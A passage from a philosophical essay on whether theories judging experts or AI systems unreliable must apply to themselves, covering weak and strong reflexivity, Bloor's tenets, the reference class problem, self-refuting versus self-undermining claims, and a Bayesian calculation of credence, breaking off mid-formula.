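# Reflexivity requirements for theories that judge experts or AI systems to be unreliable

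## The question and the terms it needs

People who argue that a class of experts is unreliable often belong to that class or use its methods. A reflexivity requirement is a rule that such people must apply their theory to themselves. The weak form requires only that the theory cover its author if she belongs to the class or if whatever makes the class unreliable affects her too. The strong form adds that the theory must still be credible after she applies it to herself. The requirement also applies to claims about AI, for instance when someone uses a language model to show that language models make too many mistakes to trust.

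Suppose a company hires a consultant to find out how reliable the consultants' reports it buys are. She takes a sample of old reports, checks the main conclusion of each against what later happened, and finds that only 40% were correct. She then sends the director a report of her findings. Since this is also a consultant's report, how much should he trust it, given what she found?

He needs to calculate how far the report's 40% figure should lower his confidence in that figure, and the result depends on what else he knows. Two quick answers are inadequate as they stand. One is that the report has a 40% chance of being correct, so he should bet against it. But if it is wrong because consultants do better than that, he has less reason to bet against it. The other is that she has undermined her own claim, so he can discard the report. These answers tend to confuse different meanings of "unreliable",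 or of "a report like this one", so the terms need to be defined before the calculation.

### The parts of a theory of unreliability

The *target class* is whatever the theorist judges to be unreliable. Here it is consultants' reports, but it could be a profession, a method or a kind of machine. The *standard* is the test of reliability, here whether a report's main conclusion held up. The evidence is the sample of old reports and the marks she gave them. Her verdict is that nobody should believe a conclusion just because a consultant reached it. Most theories of this type also include a cause, so suppose she says that consultants tell clients what the clients hope to hear, because clients decide whom to hire next time.

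The director can accept some of this and reject the rest. Her count may be sound while her explanation is a guess. Her standard may even be hard to apply to her own report. A forecast of next year's sales can be checked when the sales figures come in, but to check a claim about the quality of old reports, someone would have to redo the count.

The cause that a theory gives for unreliability matters a good deal when one applies the theory to its author. A count of how often consultants were right doesn't show whether she is in the same position as the rest. But if consultants are unreliable because they tell clients what they want to hear, the director can ask what he was hoping to hear when he hired her. If he wanted an excuse to cut the consulting budget, her own theory gives him reason to distrust her report. If she had instead blamed the difficulty of forecasting demand, her theory would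 apply less directly to her report, which forecasts nothing.

### Unreliable and anti-reliable

Reliability here means the share of answers that are right on questions of a given kind. Reliabilism, an approach in the theory of knowledge, uses this idea and ties the standing of a belief to the reliability of the process that produced it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*, 2008). Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a version that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek devised for computers. On that version, a person can be justified in believing the output of a system too complex for anyone to check step by step, provided the system yields true beliefs often enough.

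Schmidt and Blatt make two amendments, and both also apply to consultants. First, they assign the rate to a source and its user together. If a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Second, the threshold depends on the moral stakes. A user should demand at least more true beliefs than false ones, and a higher proportion when the stakes are high, as when the robot is searching a suspected bomb laboratory.

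A source is *unreliable* if it is right too seldom, on questions of a given kind, for its word alone to justify belief. At 40%, the consultants miss even the bare minimum, which is to be right more often than wrong. The director should believe the opposite of what they write only if they are *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than guessing would be. Whether they are depends on how many answers each question allowed. Suppose every report said whether a merger would make money, and half the mergers did. Guessing would score 50%, and the director could reach 60% by reversing every report. Now suppose each report picked the best warehouse site out of twenty. Guessing would score 5%, and the consultants would be right eight times as often. They would still be unreliable, but their recommendations would contain information the director could use.

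Piovarchy, in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, uses a die to show that a source can be wrong most of the time and still be informative. Someone who calls the roll right one time in six is only guessing, but someone who calls it right two times in six would be very useful to a bettor, despite also being wrong most of the time. A person who called every coin toss wrong would be as informative as one who called every toss right, and more informative than one who called 90% right. Piovarchy reserves "unreliable" for sources whose answers have little or no correlation with the truth, which is narrower than the use here.

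People who are reliably wrong are much rarer than they seem, Piovarchy argues. Somebody who knows nothing about politics would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, though it is easy to imagine him scoring close to zero, as he does on open questions such as who the president is. To get near zero on true-or-false questions, he would have to follow the evidence closely and then believe the opposite of what it supports every time. When someone does seem to do this, his errors usually depend on a reliable source. Piovarchy imagines a security guard who sits in on scientists' lectures, thinks the scientists are conspirators, and believes the opposite of whatever they say. Anyone who reverses the guard's beliefs is indirectly consulting the scientists.

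It is also hard to be consistently wrong while having consistent beliefs. If costs are about to fall and a consultant expects them to rise, he wrongly says yes when the client asks whether they will rise, but correctly says no when the client asks whether they will stay the same. So believing the opposite of everything consultants say is a poor policy, even if a narrow record on mergers might suggest it. An instrument can more easily be consistently wrong. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, mention a gauge with the ends of its scale swapped, which reads "hot" when it is cold. This requires no knowledge on the gauge's part.

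### Self-application and two things it resembles

*Self-application* means judging a theory, its author or its method by the theory's own standard. Formal work on testimony helps to show what is odd about it. Merdes and colleagues compare models of how a listener should treat a source of unknown quality, all of them Bayesian, meaning that the listener revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the simplest, which Bovens and Hartmann proposed in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer that asserts the claim with probability $a$ whatever the truth. Let $h$ be the listener's prior probability that the claim is true and $r$ the prior probability that the source is reliable. Once the source has asserted the claim, the new values are

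$$h' = \frac{h\,[r + (1-r)a]}{hr + (1-r)a}, \qquad r' = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-r)a}$$

With $h = 0.2$, $r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$, a surprising statement raises the listener's belief in the claim to about 0.43 and lowers their trust in the speaker to about 0.29.

The formulas assume that, before anyone speaks, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent. For most subjects this is harmless. Whether vaccines cause autism doesn't affect whether the acquaintance who says so online is careful. But Merdes and colleagues note an exception for claims about human psychology. If people suffer from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what they already believe, then whoever reports this is less likely to be reliable. The consultant's report is also an exception because her claim is partly about herself, so the director can't simply put his numbers into the formulas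 above.

This differs from the reply "you too", though the two are easily confused. Suppose the director's deputy reads the report and says, "She's a consultant herself." If he means that her finding is therefore false, he has committed the *tu quoque* fallacy. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, gives the stock case of a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son has a fair complaint, but the father's habit has no bearing on whether smoking is unhealthy.

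Aikin himself thinks replies of this sort are often indirectly relevant, because they can be evidence against the speaker's authority. If the father never acts on his advice, he may not believe it, and then his word gives us less reason to accept it. But the lapses have to be regular, recent and in similar circumstances. A vegetarian who gives in and eats ribs once is weak-willed but still sincere. A parent who stays up later than a small child isn't applying a double standard, since adults need less sleep.

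Self-application can occur even if the consultant is sincere and follows her own advice to the letter. Her finding that 40% of reports from consultants were correct counts against her own report, whereas the father's smoking is no part of his case against smoking. Both the finding and the smoking bear on how far to take the speaker's word. If the consultant attaches her list of old reports and their outcomes, the director can have someone else redo the count, and then he relies on her only for the way she drew the sample.

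The word "reflexivity" can confuse readers because it is used in different senses. Sociologists of science have used it for the demand that a theory of how scientists form their beliefs should also apply to sociologists, and a reflexivity requirement uses the word in this sense. Many philosophers of science use it for a causal effect. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, defines reflexivity, roughly, as what happens when studying or theorising about a target influences the target. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) takes a standard example from a 1963 article by Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price, the growers believe him and switch land to other uses, and the glut never comes. Harel prefers to call this "reactivity", since what matters is that people react to a belief the prediction has given them. Marchionni, Zahle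 and Godman discuss it alongside looping effects, performativity and self-fulfilling prophecies, so a reader may meet it under any of these names.

The consultant's report could have an effect like that. If clients read it and start checking the advice they buy, consultants may take more trouble, and next year's figure may be 55%. Her 40% would still have been correct for the reports she sampled. Self-application doesn't require the report to affect other consultants. If the director had locked it in a drawer unread, it would have changed nobody's habits, but its claim would still have applied to it because it was a consultant's report.

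Causal reflexivity isn't always much of an obstacle to knowledge. Northcott gives the example of domestic dogs, which people have reshaped over perhaps 15,000 years of breeding. Breeders can still predict roughly what their interventions will do, because the relation between breeding and traits is stable. Northcott sees a greater problem in fragile relations, which hold in some places but not others, when no one can predict where.

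### The reference class problem

So far the director has judged the report only by the 40% success rate of consultants' reports. But the report is also a statistical study, and the work of a particular author. Suppose that statistical studies of this sort are right 75% of the time, and that four of her five earlier reports held up. He now has 40%, 75% and 80% to choose from, and he can't work out which to use by arithmetic alone. Philosophers call the group whose success rate someone uses to judge a single case its *reference class*, and the difficulty of choosing one the *reference class problem*. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) is a modern treatment of it.

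Reliabilists face their own version of this problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes he is looking at a computer. The process that produced his belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at that very place and time. All three descriptions fit, but the processes they describe may have different success rates.

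The third description also shows why narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. Five earlier reports are weak evidence of an author's reliability, and the class of reports on consultants that she sent to this director has only one member, the report in question. Its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the director can't tell which without already knowing whether the report is correct.

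With this much freedom, people can choose a reference class because it gives the answer they want. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* complains that this is almost always possible. A friend called Josh is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe, and any of these could define the group. Similarly, the consultant's critics will call her work a consultant's report, her friends will call it a statistical study, and both descriptions will be true. Aikin meets a similar difficulty with William Bennett, a public moralist who turned out to gamble. Bennett's gambling undermines what he said about honesty only if gambling and honesty belong to the same area of competence, which Aikin doubts.

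*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A firm that bought a thousand reports a year could learn which features of a report correlate with correctness, but the director has only one report to judge.

For the single case, Piovarchy's work is more useful, although it concerns a different situation, in which people find that they share a belief with a group they think badly of. The agreement is seldom a reason for doubt by itself. Piovarchy argues that people do have reason to lose confidence when they learn that they had misjudged how common an unreliable process is among people like them. A sober person who learns that most drunk people overrate their own looks, for example, has learned nothing about his own judgment.

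On this view, the cause the consultant proposed is the best guide to choosing the class. If consultants go wrong by pleasing their clients, the relevant rate is the one for reports whose client wanted a particular answer, whoever wrote them and whether or not they contain statistics. That class cuts across all three the director started with. He may well have no figure for it, and if the consultant's explanation was only a guess, the choice of class is a guess too.

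## Weak and strong reflexivity defined

Writers on knowledge apply "weak" and "strong" to several things. Hamati-Ataya (2018), in *The "Vocation" Redux*, examines the scholar's vocation from the perspective of "strong reflexivity". An earlier paper, *Outline for a Reflexive Epistemology* (Hamati-Ataya, 2014), treats every knower as having a place in society and their own purposes. The sociologist David Bloor named his approach the "Strong Programme" because it covers the content of scientific knowledge, which a "Weak Programme" would leave out. Timur, in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, discusses that programme and distinguishes weak from strong relativism. These uses don't settle what the two words should mean for a theory that judges experts to be unreliable, so the weak and strong forms of the requirement rest on working definitions.

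The consultant satisfies the weak form if her finding covers her own report, and the strong form only if the director still has good reason to believe the finding after applying it to that report.

### Bloor's four tenets

A well-known reflexivity requirement comes from Bloor's *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976, 1991). Bloor complained that sociologists had studied many kinds of belief but not the content of science, as if its rationality put it beyond empirical research. He wanted them to count as knowledge whatever people in a community confidently believe and live by, and to explain scientific beliefs the same way as any others.

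He set out four tenets for this work. Suppose a sociologist is studying two groups of doctors. One adopted a new treatment that worked, and the other adopted one that didn't.

1. *Causality.* She should look for the conditions that led each group to its belief. Training and rivalry between hospitals might be among them, and Bloor allows for causes that aren't social.
2. *Impartiality.* She should explain the true belief as well as the false one.
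3. *Symmetry.* She should use the same types of cause for both. She can't put the first group's belief down to the evidence and the second group's down to its funding.
4. *Reflexivity.* Her patterns of explanation must in principle apply to sociology too. If training and rivalry help to explain what doctors believe, causes of that sort should help to explain why she believes Bloor.

Bloor wrote that without the fourth tenet, sociology would be "a standing refutation of its own theories". He required the tenet because he wanted general explanations. If a theory covers how all beliefs arise, sociologists whose beliefs arise in some other way are a counterexample to it. Manier notes in *Levels of Reflexivity* that Bloor claimed to establish laws and to test a general theory of how social factors and ideas affect each other.

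The philosopher Robert Nola has put this more formally, as Timur reports. Write $xBp$ for "person $x$ believes $p$". The causality tenet then becomes

$$\text{for all } x \text{ and } p:\ \text{if } xBp, \text{ then some condition } C_x \text{ causes } xBp.$$

Substituting the Strong Programme itself for $p$ gives the reflexivity tenet, that when people believe the programme, some condition involving them causes them to believe it. On this reading, the fourth tenet is only a special case of the first, so it adds nothing to a causal theory that is already fully general. It does, however, keep the author from quietly exempting her own beliefs.

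Bloor's tenet is a version of the weak form, since it says what the theory must cover but not how the theory will fare. It is also milder than a theory of expert failure, because it doesn't judge anyone to be unreliable. Bloor thought that having a cause has no bearing on whether a belief is true, and he cited research in which a certain level of hunger and anxiety helped people learn. A sociologist who discovers the social causes of her own belief hasn't yet found a reason to doubt it, and those causes might even count in its favor. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* argues that sociologists should also explain scientific rationality, including what sets science apart from non-science, by the institutions that sustain it. Explaining a well-run sociology department this way could raise a reader's confidence in its work.

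Bloor worried that the theory would be refuted if it left out sociology itself. A theory that fails the strong form has a different problem, which arises when its author applies it to herself. Gruenberg, writing in 1978, was closer to this second problem. *For reflexivity as an epistemic criterion of ontological coherence* (Bouzanis, 2017) quotes Gruenberg's question of how anyone can evaluate whether a theory is true if it explains beliefs by social conditions and such conditions must also explain the theory.

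Bouzanis's own test requires every general theory of society to allow for a person who can reflect, fallibly, on that theory. If the theory makes people into puppets of their culture, its author can't coherently claim to have thought it through. Like strong reflexivity, this test concerns the outcome of applying a theory to itself, but it is easier to pass. A theory could grant that its author can reflect and still imply that people who reflect on such matters usually get them wrong.

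Timur and Bouzanis also disagree about determinism, the view that prior causes fix everything that happens, and the two forms of reflexivity help to explain why. Timur asks whether determinism applies to determinists, and points out that they can accept that something caused their belief. Bouzanis asks whether determinism leaves its believers able to judge it, and objects that a determinist theory of society denies its author the agency she used in reaching it. His objection works against a determinist who says that nobody ever reflects, but not obviously against one who says that people do reflect and that their reflection has causes.

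### The two forms as conditions on a theory

Suppose a theory $T$ judges a target class $C$ by a standard $S$, and its verdict $V$ is that members of $C$ are unreliable on questions of a certain kind. It may also name a cause $K$. The exact definitions of the two forms are then conditions on $T$:

- *Weak:* if the author of $T$ or the method behind it belongs to $C$, or if $K$ affects either of them, then $V$ applies to $T$.
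- *Strong:* the weak condition holds, and when someone judges $T$ by $S$, taking account of $V$ wherever it applies, $T$ is still credible.

The weak form doesn't entail the strong. Mäki (2004), in *Economic Epistemology*, describes an argument that uses economics to assess economics. It meets the weak form but, on one reading, fails the strong. Academics spend time and money finding papers worth reading, choosing whom to hire and monitoring the quality of each other's work. These costs are lower if research is formal and follows strict rules, and higher if it deals with real-world complexities. If the cheapest arrangement prevails, economists will tend to study mathematical fictions rather than facts. Mäki concludes that, if cost is the deciding factor, nobody should rely on the best economics for knowledge about the world.

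This argument is itself a piece of economics, and Mäki admits that it rests on simplifying assumptions like any other, so it applies to its own method. If economists' models are a poor guide to the facts, this model is a poor guide to the facts about economists. Mäki avoids the problem by claiming only that the model describes how economics might work. Anyone who cites it as proof that economists don't know much about the world has a theory that fails the strong form.

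Mäki had tried a similar exercise in *Science as a Free Market* (1999), where he applied free-market economics to economic research. He concluded that free-market economics either defeats itself or needs two concepts of a free market, one for the ordinary economy and one for science. A reply, *On science as a free market*, agrees that economics should apply to the conduct of economic research but criticizes both his case for the test and how he carried it out. One can therefore accept that a theory applies to its author's own field and still dispute what follows from applying it.

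A theory can also pass both tests. Mäki discusses models by the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Alvin Goldman (the latter with Moshe Shaked) in which scientists want credit for their discoveries. Goldman and Shaked found that under certain conditions this motive helps scientists reach the truth, though not quite as well as a desire for truth would. If Goldman and Shaked also wanted credit, their theory would apply to them, but it wouldn't give readers much reason to distrust them, since on their account people who want credit can still find things out. Mäki also describes models of herding, in which each researcher copies the others because he believes they know something he doesn't. If a theorist had taken up herding models because they were in fashion, readers would have more reason to distrust him.

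The strong form includes the weak form and therefore entails it. A thinner version of the strong form, which requires only that a theory would pass its own test, doesn't entail the weak form. For example, a consultant with an excellent record might declare all consultants unreliable except herself and give no reason for the exception. She would pass her own test, but she still breaks the weak form because she belongs to the class and has left herself out.

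The strong form also constrains some theories that satisfy the weak form automatically. A theory satisfies the weak form automatically if its author is outside the class it judges unreliable, uses none of that class's methods and is unaffected by the cause of the unreliability. Under the strong form, her theory must still meet the standard it sets for others. Whether a relevant difference can exempt her from this requirement is a separate question.

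### Four hard cases

Suppose a judge reviews disputes over judges' pensions and reports that any judge who hears one favours the judges. She is a judge with a pension, so under the weak form her conclusion applies to her own report. But the bias she describes would have pushed her towards clearing her colleagues, and she did the opposite. Unless she had something else to gain, applying her theory to her makes the report more credible. If she had found instead that judges decide these cases carelessly, self-application would not make her report more credible, because carelessness could have led her either way. The result of self-application therefore depends on both the direction and the frequency of the errors implied by the theory.

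Suppose an inspector of shop scales weighs the same block on each shop's scale and on her own, and fails any shop whose reading differs from hers by more than 1%. She fails ninety shops out of a hundred, nearly all for reading about 3% low. Then a laboratory finds that her own scale reads 3% high. Her scale fails her own test, so she can no longer rely on her verdicts about the shops. Her recorded readings are still useful, because anyone who corrects for the error can see that most of the shops she failed had accurate scales and that the ten she passed had scales that read high. If her scale's error had varied randomly from day to day, no one could learn much from the readings.

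This example depends on the laboratory having a better scale. Turner (2019) asks what anyone can say about massive expert error, where such help may be missing. If one expert makes a mistake, others can judge it by the profession's standards, poll the experts, or wait for a refutation that everyone accepts. When the whole profession is wrong, its standards may be part of the error. A critic can then trust her own judgment over the consensus, but if she learned that judgment from the profession, she is in the same position as the inspector before the laboratory called.

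The third case is a critic from outside the profession. A newspaper columnist writes that economists' forecasts are poor because economists lose nothing when they are wrong. If the target class is economists, she is outside it. But if columnists also lose nothing when they are wrong, the cause she gives affects her too, and the weak form applies to her column. A theorist can also define the class broadly enough to include an outsider. In his response to the *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure* (2019), the economist Roger Koppl defines an expert as anyone paid for their opinion, which would include most columnists.

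An outsider to the profession may have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but that alone doesn't make her reliable. Koppl denies that anyone can be a "grand meta-expert" above all the lesser ones, because that person would have to know everything (quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek, 2020). The columnist doesn't share the economists' particular loyalties, but she may be unable to tell a bad forecast from a good one that was unlucky. The strong form of reflexivity would require her to show that her own judgments of forecasts are reliable.

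Finally, an author may call herself fallible but not worthless. Suppose she reviews a hundred surveys of research in her field and reports that about 70 reached the right main conclusion. She adds that her own review is a survey too, and that readers should treat it accordingly. This meets the weak form, but whether it meets the strong form depends on how reliable she thinks a survey must be. If she asks only that it be right more often than wrong, her review passes, but then she hasn't called surveys unreliable. If she says that nobody should believe a survey on its word alone unless surveys are right 90% of the time, her own review falls short too, and readers need to look at her evidence. Admitting that she is fallible therefore meets the strong form only if her own work meets the standard she sets for others. Since Schmidt and Blatt's threshold rises with the moral stakes, the same review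 might be good enough for choosing a thesis topic but not for choosing a drug.

### Arguments for a requirement

The simplest argument is that people should treat like cases alike. If the consultant's report resembles the others in every way that matters to her theory, she has no grounds for judging it differently. Bouzanis makes the point for social theory in general, noting that someone who offers ideas about what people in society can know is also a person in society. Koppl cites a similar remark by David Levy and Sandra Peart, who want to put the economist in the model because economic experts share a motivational structure with the people they study. The argument covers only cases that are alike in the relevant respect, so the columnist doesn't necessarily share the economists' faults just because she is human.

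A second argument is that nobody can gain an exemption just by declaring one. If the consultant could, so could every consultant on her list, and her theory would soon apply to no one. Bouzanis borrows a comparison from Cornelius Castoriadis, in which a philosopher who exempts himself from his own account of human thought has to pose as a prophet with special access to the truth, whose pronouncements allow no further enquiry.

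Koppl (2022), in *The Cacophony within Law and Macroeconomics*, gives a more practical reason. Economists often recommend a policy without saying anything about the people who will carry it out. They are then relying on an unstated assumption about those people, perhaps that they are perfectly disinterested. Koppl therefore wants theorists to model everyone in the system, including themselves. If the consultant leaves herself out of her theory that consultants please their clients, her readers are likely to assume that she is the only exception, and they may never notice the assumption.

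The third argument concerns causes. If clients' wishes distort consultants' reports, they should also distort a theorist's account of expert failure when they bear on her in the same way. Bloor goes further. His symmetry tenet rules out explaining true and false beliefs by different types of cause. He was opposing Imre Lakatos, who explained scientists' rational beliefs by the logic of science and left only their departures from it to sociology. The theorist can agree with Lakatos that experts go right because of evidence and wrong because of their interests, but she can't assume that her own theory is one of the cases that went right. She has to check whether her interests influenced it, as she did for everyone else.

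These arguments support only the weak form, because they all concern whom the theory covers. A theorist could accept all of them and still have a theory that nobody should believe. The case for the strong form is that she asks her readers both to adopt her standard and to believe her theory, and they can't do both if the theory doesn't meet the standard. She can avoid this conflict by asking for less, for instance by offering her list of old reports for others to check instead of asking anyone to take her word. So the strong form is best understood as a condition on asking to be believed, and a theory that fails it could still be true.

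### Objections

One objection is that self-examination never ends, because a critic who uncovers a theory's assumptions has to make assumptions of her own, which someone should then examine. Bouzanis describes the dilemma this creates for relativists about knowledge. If they stop examining assumptions, they seem to admit that they have found a secure foundation after all, and if they never stop, they have no stable claims to make. He notes that the sociologist Melvin Pollner was too enthusiastic about uncovering hidden assumptions to worry about this.

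Bouzanis's own remedy is to separate two senses of "reflexivity". One is self-reflection, which people do and can always do more of. The other, which the requirement concerns, is a property of theories: what a theory implies about whoever holds it. To apply the weak form, the director has to find out whether a consultant wrote the report and whether she was under pressure to please him, and then decide how much of her case still holds. He could go on to doubt his own decision, but he could do that with any report on any subject, so the regress is not a special problem for theories that apply to themselves.

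Groups can also check each other, which avoids the need for an endless series of checkers. Mäki suggests that philosophers should monitor economics, and that scientists and other philosophers should monitor philosophy. If philosophers and scientists have different weaknesses, each group can catch some of the other's errors without either being the final authority. This reply fails only for a theory that judges everyone unreliable, because whoever checked the theory would be unreliable too.

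Koppl has a related doubt about whether people can examine themselves at all. He compares the theorist to a character in a novel by Pirandello who tries in vain to catch himself unawares in a mirror and see himself as a stranger would. But under the requirement, someone other than the author can do the examining. The consultant may be unable to tell whether she was trying to please the director, but his deputy, who read her instructions and knows what the director hoped to hear, could probably make a better guess.

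The other main objection is that reflexivity turns into display. Karl Weick warns that growing attention to the theorist's self could make reflexivity an end in itself rather than a means to better theory. Michael Lynch, whose criticisms Bouzanis sets out, thinks it pointless to make scientists list every presupposition and circumstance behind each statement. He argues that reflexivity has no special merit in general and that its value depends on who uses it and for what. He also holds that a project that takes apart other people's claims to objectivity is in principle no less open to question than those claims.

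This objection has some force against the weak form, which the consultant can satisfy by writing "I am a consultant too, and my finding applies to me" and then carrying on as before. Readers may trust her more for her candour, although she has given them no new evidence about her count. The strong form is harder to satisfy by confession, because admitting a fault doesn't remove it. She would have to do something like let someone else draw the sample, publish her records, or state her conclusion with less confidence. Lynch's complaint about endless lists is also much weaker if she only has to discuss the faults her theory attributes to others. She needn't mention her schooling or her politics unless she has claimed that schooling or politics leads consultants astray.

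## Whether failing its own test refutes a theory

The director's deputy is unmoved by the consultant's candour. He thinks her finding disposes of itself, and he offers an argument from self-application:

1. Consultants' reports are unreliable.
2. The finding that they are unreliable comes from a consultant's report.
3. The word of an unreliable source doesn't justify belief.
4. The director has only the consultant's word for the finding.
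5. So he has no justification for believing it.

People who argue this way often forget to mention that the director has only her word to support the finding. (Markus Seidel makes this kind of charge against Moti Mizrahi, who used experts' research to argue that expert opinion is weak evidence.) They may also conclude that the finding is false, which doesn't follow.

### Testing the premises

The deputy wants to reject the finding that consultants' reports are unreliable, so it is awkward for him to assert it. If he does, he is telling the director both that consultants are unreliable and that nobody has grounds for thinking so. He does better to suppose it for the sake of argument, which lets him attack it without believing it. Either consultants' reports are unreliable, in which case the consultant's word isn't enough to support her finding, or they are reliable, in which case her finding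 is false. Chevarie-Cossette defends arguments with this structure, which philosophers since Epicurus have used against determinism, scepticism and other sweeping doctrines. According to these arguments, we can have reasons to believe the doctrine only if it is false. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that believing something is self-defeating if we know that it is either false or unsupported.

The finding comes from a consultant's report, which matters only if the report answers the kind of question that consultants get wrong. If the 40% figure comes from their merger forecasts, the director can't infer much from it about how well a consultant can count.

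The premise about unreliable sources is true by definition. But an unreliable source can still provide evidence, as the consultants who chose warehouse sites did. So even if the argument succeeds, the director may have reason to be more confident of the finding than he was before he read it.

The weakest premise is that he has only her word. If she attached her list, he can gather the available evidence and arguments and assess them for himself, which Huemer (2005) calls critical thinking. He would then believe the 40% figure mainly because of what happened to the mergers and warehouses.

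Some cosmological theories seem to imply that most observers are Boltzmann brains, which exist only for a moment and have false memories and experiences. A physicist who accepted such a theory would have to conclude that she was probably mistaken about the evidence for it. In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, Wallace (2022) distinguishes *primary evidence*, which directly supports a theory, from *proximal evidence*, which is our evidence for the primary evidence and consists largely of records and testimony. He argues that the apparent evidence for such theories doesn't support them.

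In the consultant's case, the outcomes of the old reports are primary evidence and her letter to the director is proximal evidence. Her theory gives the director a reason to doubt the letter, but no reason to doubt the company's accounts, where he can look up what the mergers earned. A physicist who believes she is a Boltzmann brain can't make a similar check, because her theory gives her reason to doubt every record she seems to remember.

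Checking is harder if only consultants know how to do it. Suppose the director hires two more consultants to redo the count separately, and each has to say which of ten bands the true figure falls in, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. If each is right only 40% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine bands, both will be right 16% of the time and both will give the same wrong answer 4% of the time. So when they agree, they are right four times out of five, although neither is reliable alone. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If both tell the director what he hopes to hear, they will agree whether or not they are right.

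The deputy's argument most threatens a theory when the theory's evidence is itself an example of the suspect reasoning. Suppose a philosopher argues that philosophical arguments seldom justify their conclusions. In *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification*, Liu (2025) asks whether such scepticism defeats itself. The philosopher can publish every step of her argument, but her readers have to assess it with the philosophical judgment she has told them not to trust. If she had instead counted how often philosophers contradict each other, her readers could check at least the count without relying on that judgment.

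### Self-refuting and self-undermining claims

A claim is *self-refuting* if it can't be true when it applies to itself. Suppose the consultant had written that every conclusion in a consultant's report is false. If this is the conclusion of her own report, it can't be true, because its truth would make it false. The director can reject it without looking at any old reports. He can also infer that some other consultant has reached a true conclusion, since otherwise hers would be true.

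A claim is *self-undermining* if it may be true but, if true, weakens the grounds for believing it. Suppose a consultant concludes that about 40% of consultants' conclusions are true. This conclusion could be among the 40%, and it undermines itself only for a reader who relies on the consultant's word. A director who has checked the outcomes in the accounts can accept it without weakening their grounds for it. So whether a claim is self-undermining depends on someone's grounds for believing it, whereas a self-refuting claim fails on any grounds.

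The word "about" is necessary. Suppose the consultant had claimed that exactly 40 of a hundred reports are correct, and hers was one of the hundred. If 40 of the other 99 are correct, her claim is paradoxical. If it is true, 41 reports are correct, so it is false. If it is false, exactly 40 are correct, so it is true. She avoids the problem by counting only old reports, or by giving an approximate figure that one more correct report would not make false.

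Some claims become false only when a particular person makes them. "No consultant has ever written about the reliability of consultants" might be true until a consultant writes it. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) counts claims like this as self-defeating, because asserting them is inconsistent with their content. The consultant's 40% isn't self-defeating in this way either.

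Philosophers don't all use these words the same way. *Hoisted by Their Own Petards* uses "self-undermining" for positions that can't avoid inconsistency when they refer to themselves, which would be self-refuting on the definitions above. It therefore helps to check whether a critic who makes the charge has found a contradiction or only a loss of support.

### How confident the director should be

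Now suppose the consultant has lost her list, so the director has only her word as evidence. He thinks consultants' reports are 40% accurate if her theory is true and 90% accurate if it is false. How confident should he be that it is true?

One approach is to trust a source exactly as much as one expects it to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a version for doubts about oneself, in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores the difficulties of thinking about oneself this way. Let $x$ be the director's credence in the theory, meaning his degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. He expects the report's accuracy to be 0.4 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it isn't, so the rule requires

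$$x = 0.4x + 0.9(1-x).$$

This simplifies to $1.5x = 0.9$, so $x = 0.6$.

He can also reach this number by revising his credence repeatedly. If he starts by believing the theory completely, he should expect the report to be 40% accurate, so he lowers his credence to 0.4. He then thinks consultants are probably better than she claims, and the accuracy he expects rises to 0.70. He raises his credence to match, which lowers the expected accuracy to 0.55. The next revision raises it to 0.625, and the values continue towards 0.6, where he has no further reason to change his mind. If he bets against the report or throws it away, which were the quick answers from the beginning, he stops this process too early.

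In general, if the source has accuracy $a$ when the theory is true and $b$ when it is false, the rule gives

$$x = \frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

The formula can give nearly even odds to a theory that can't be true. Suppose $b$ stays at 0.9 and the theory is that consultants are never right, so that $a = 0$. The formula then gives the theory a credence of about 0.47. But if the theory comes from a consultant's report, it is self-refuting and should get a credence of zero.

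The fault is in the term $0.9(1-x)$. It represents a 90% chance that the report is correct if the theory is false. But the report's conclusion *is* the theory, so if the theory is false, the report is wrong. Likewise, if the theory is true, the report is right, and its chance of being right is 1 rather than 0.4. With these corrections, the equation becomes

$$x = 1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot (1-x),$$

which is true for any $x$ and gives the director no guidance at all.

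Before the director opens the report, he knows only that it comes from a consultant, and he can reasonably give it a 40% chance of being right if consultants are bad and a 90% chance if they are good. Once he reads the report's claim that consultants are bad, he knows that the report is right if and only if consultants are bad. The 40% and 90% figures then no longer apply, but the rule keeps using them.

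Ordinary Bayesian conditioning asks something different: how likely was a consultant to write this report if the theory is true, and how likely if it is false? Suppose there were only two possible verdicts, that consultants are 40% accurate or that they are 90% accurate. Suppose also that consultants do as well on this question as on others. If the theory is true, she had a 40% chance of reaching the correct verdict, which is the damning one. If it is false, she had only a 10% chance of reaching the damning verdict by mistake. If the director's credence before reading the report was $p$, it should now be

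$$\frac{0.4p}{0.4p + 0.1(1-p)}.$$

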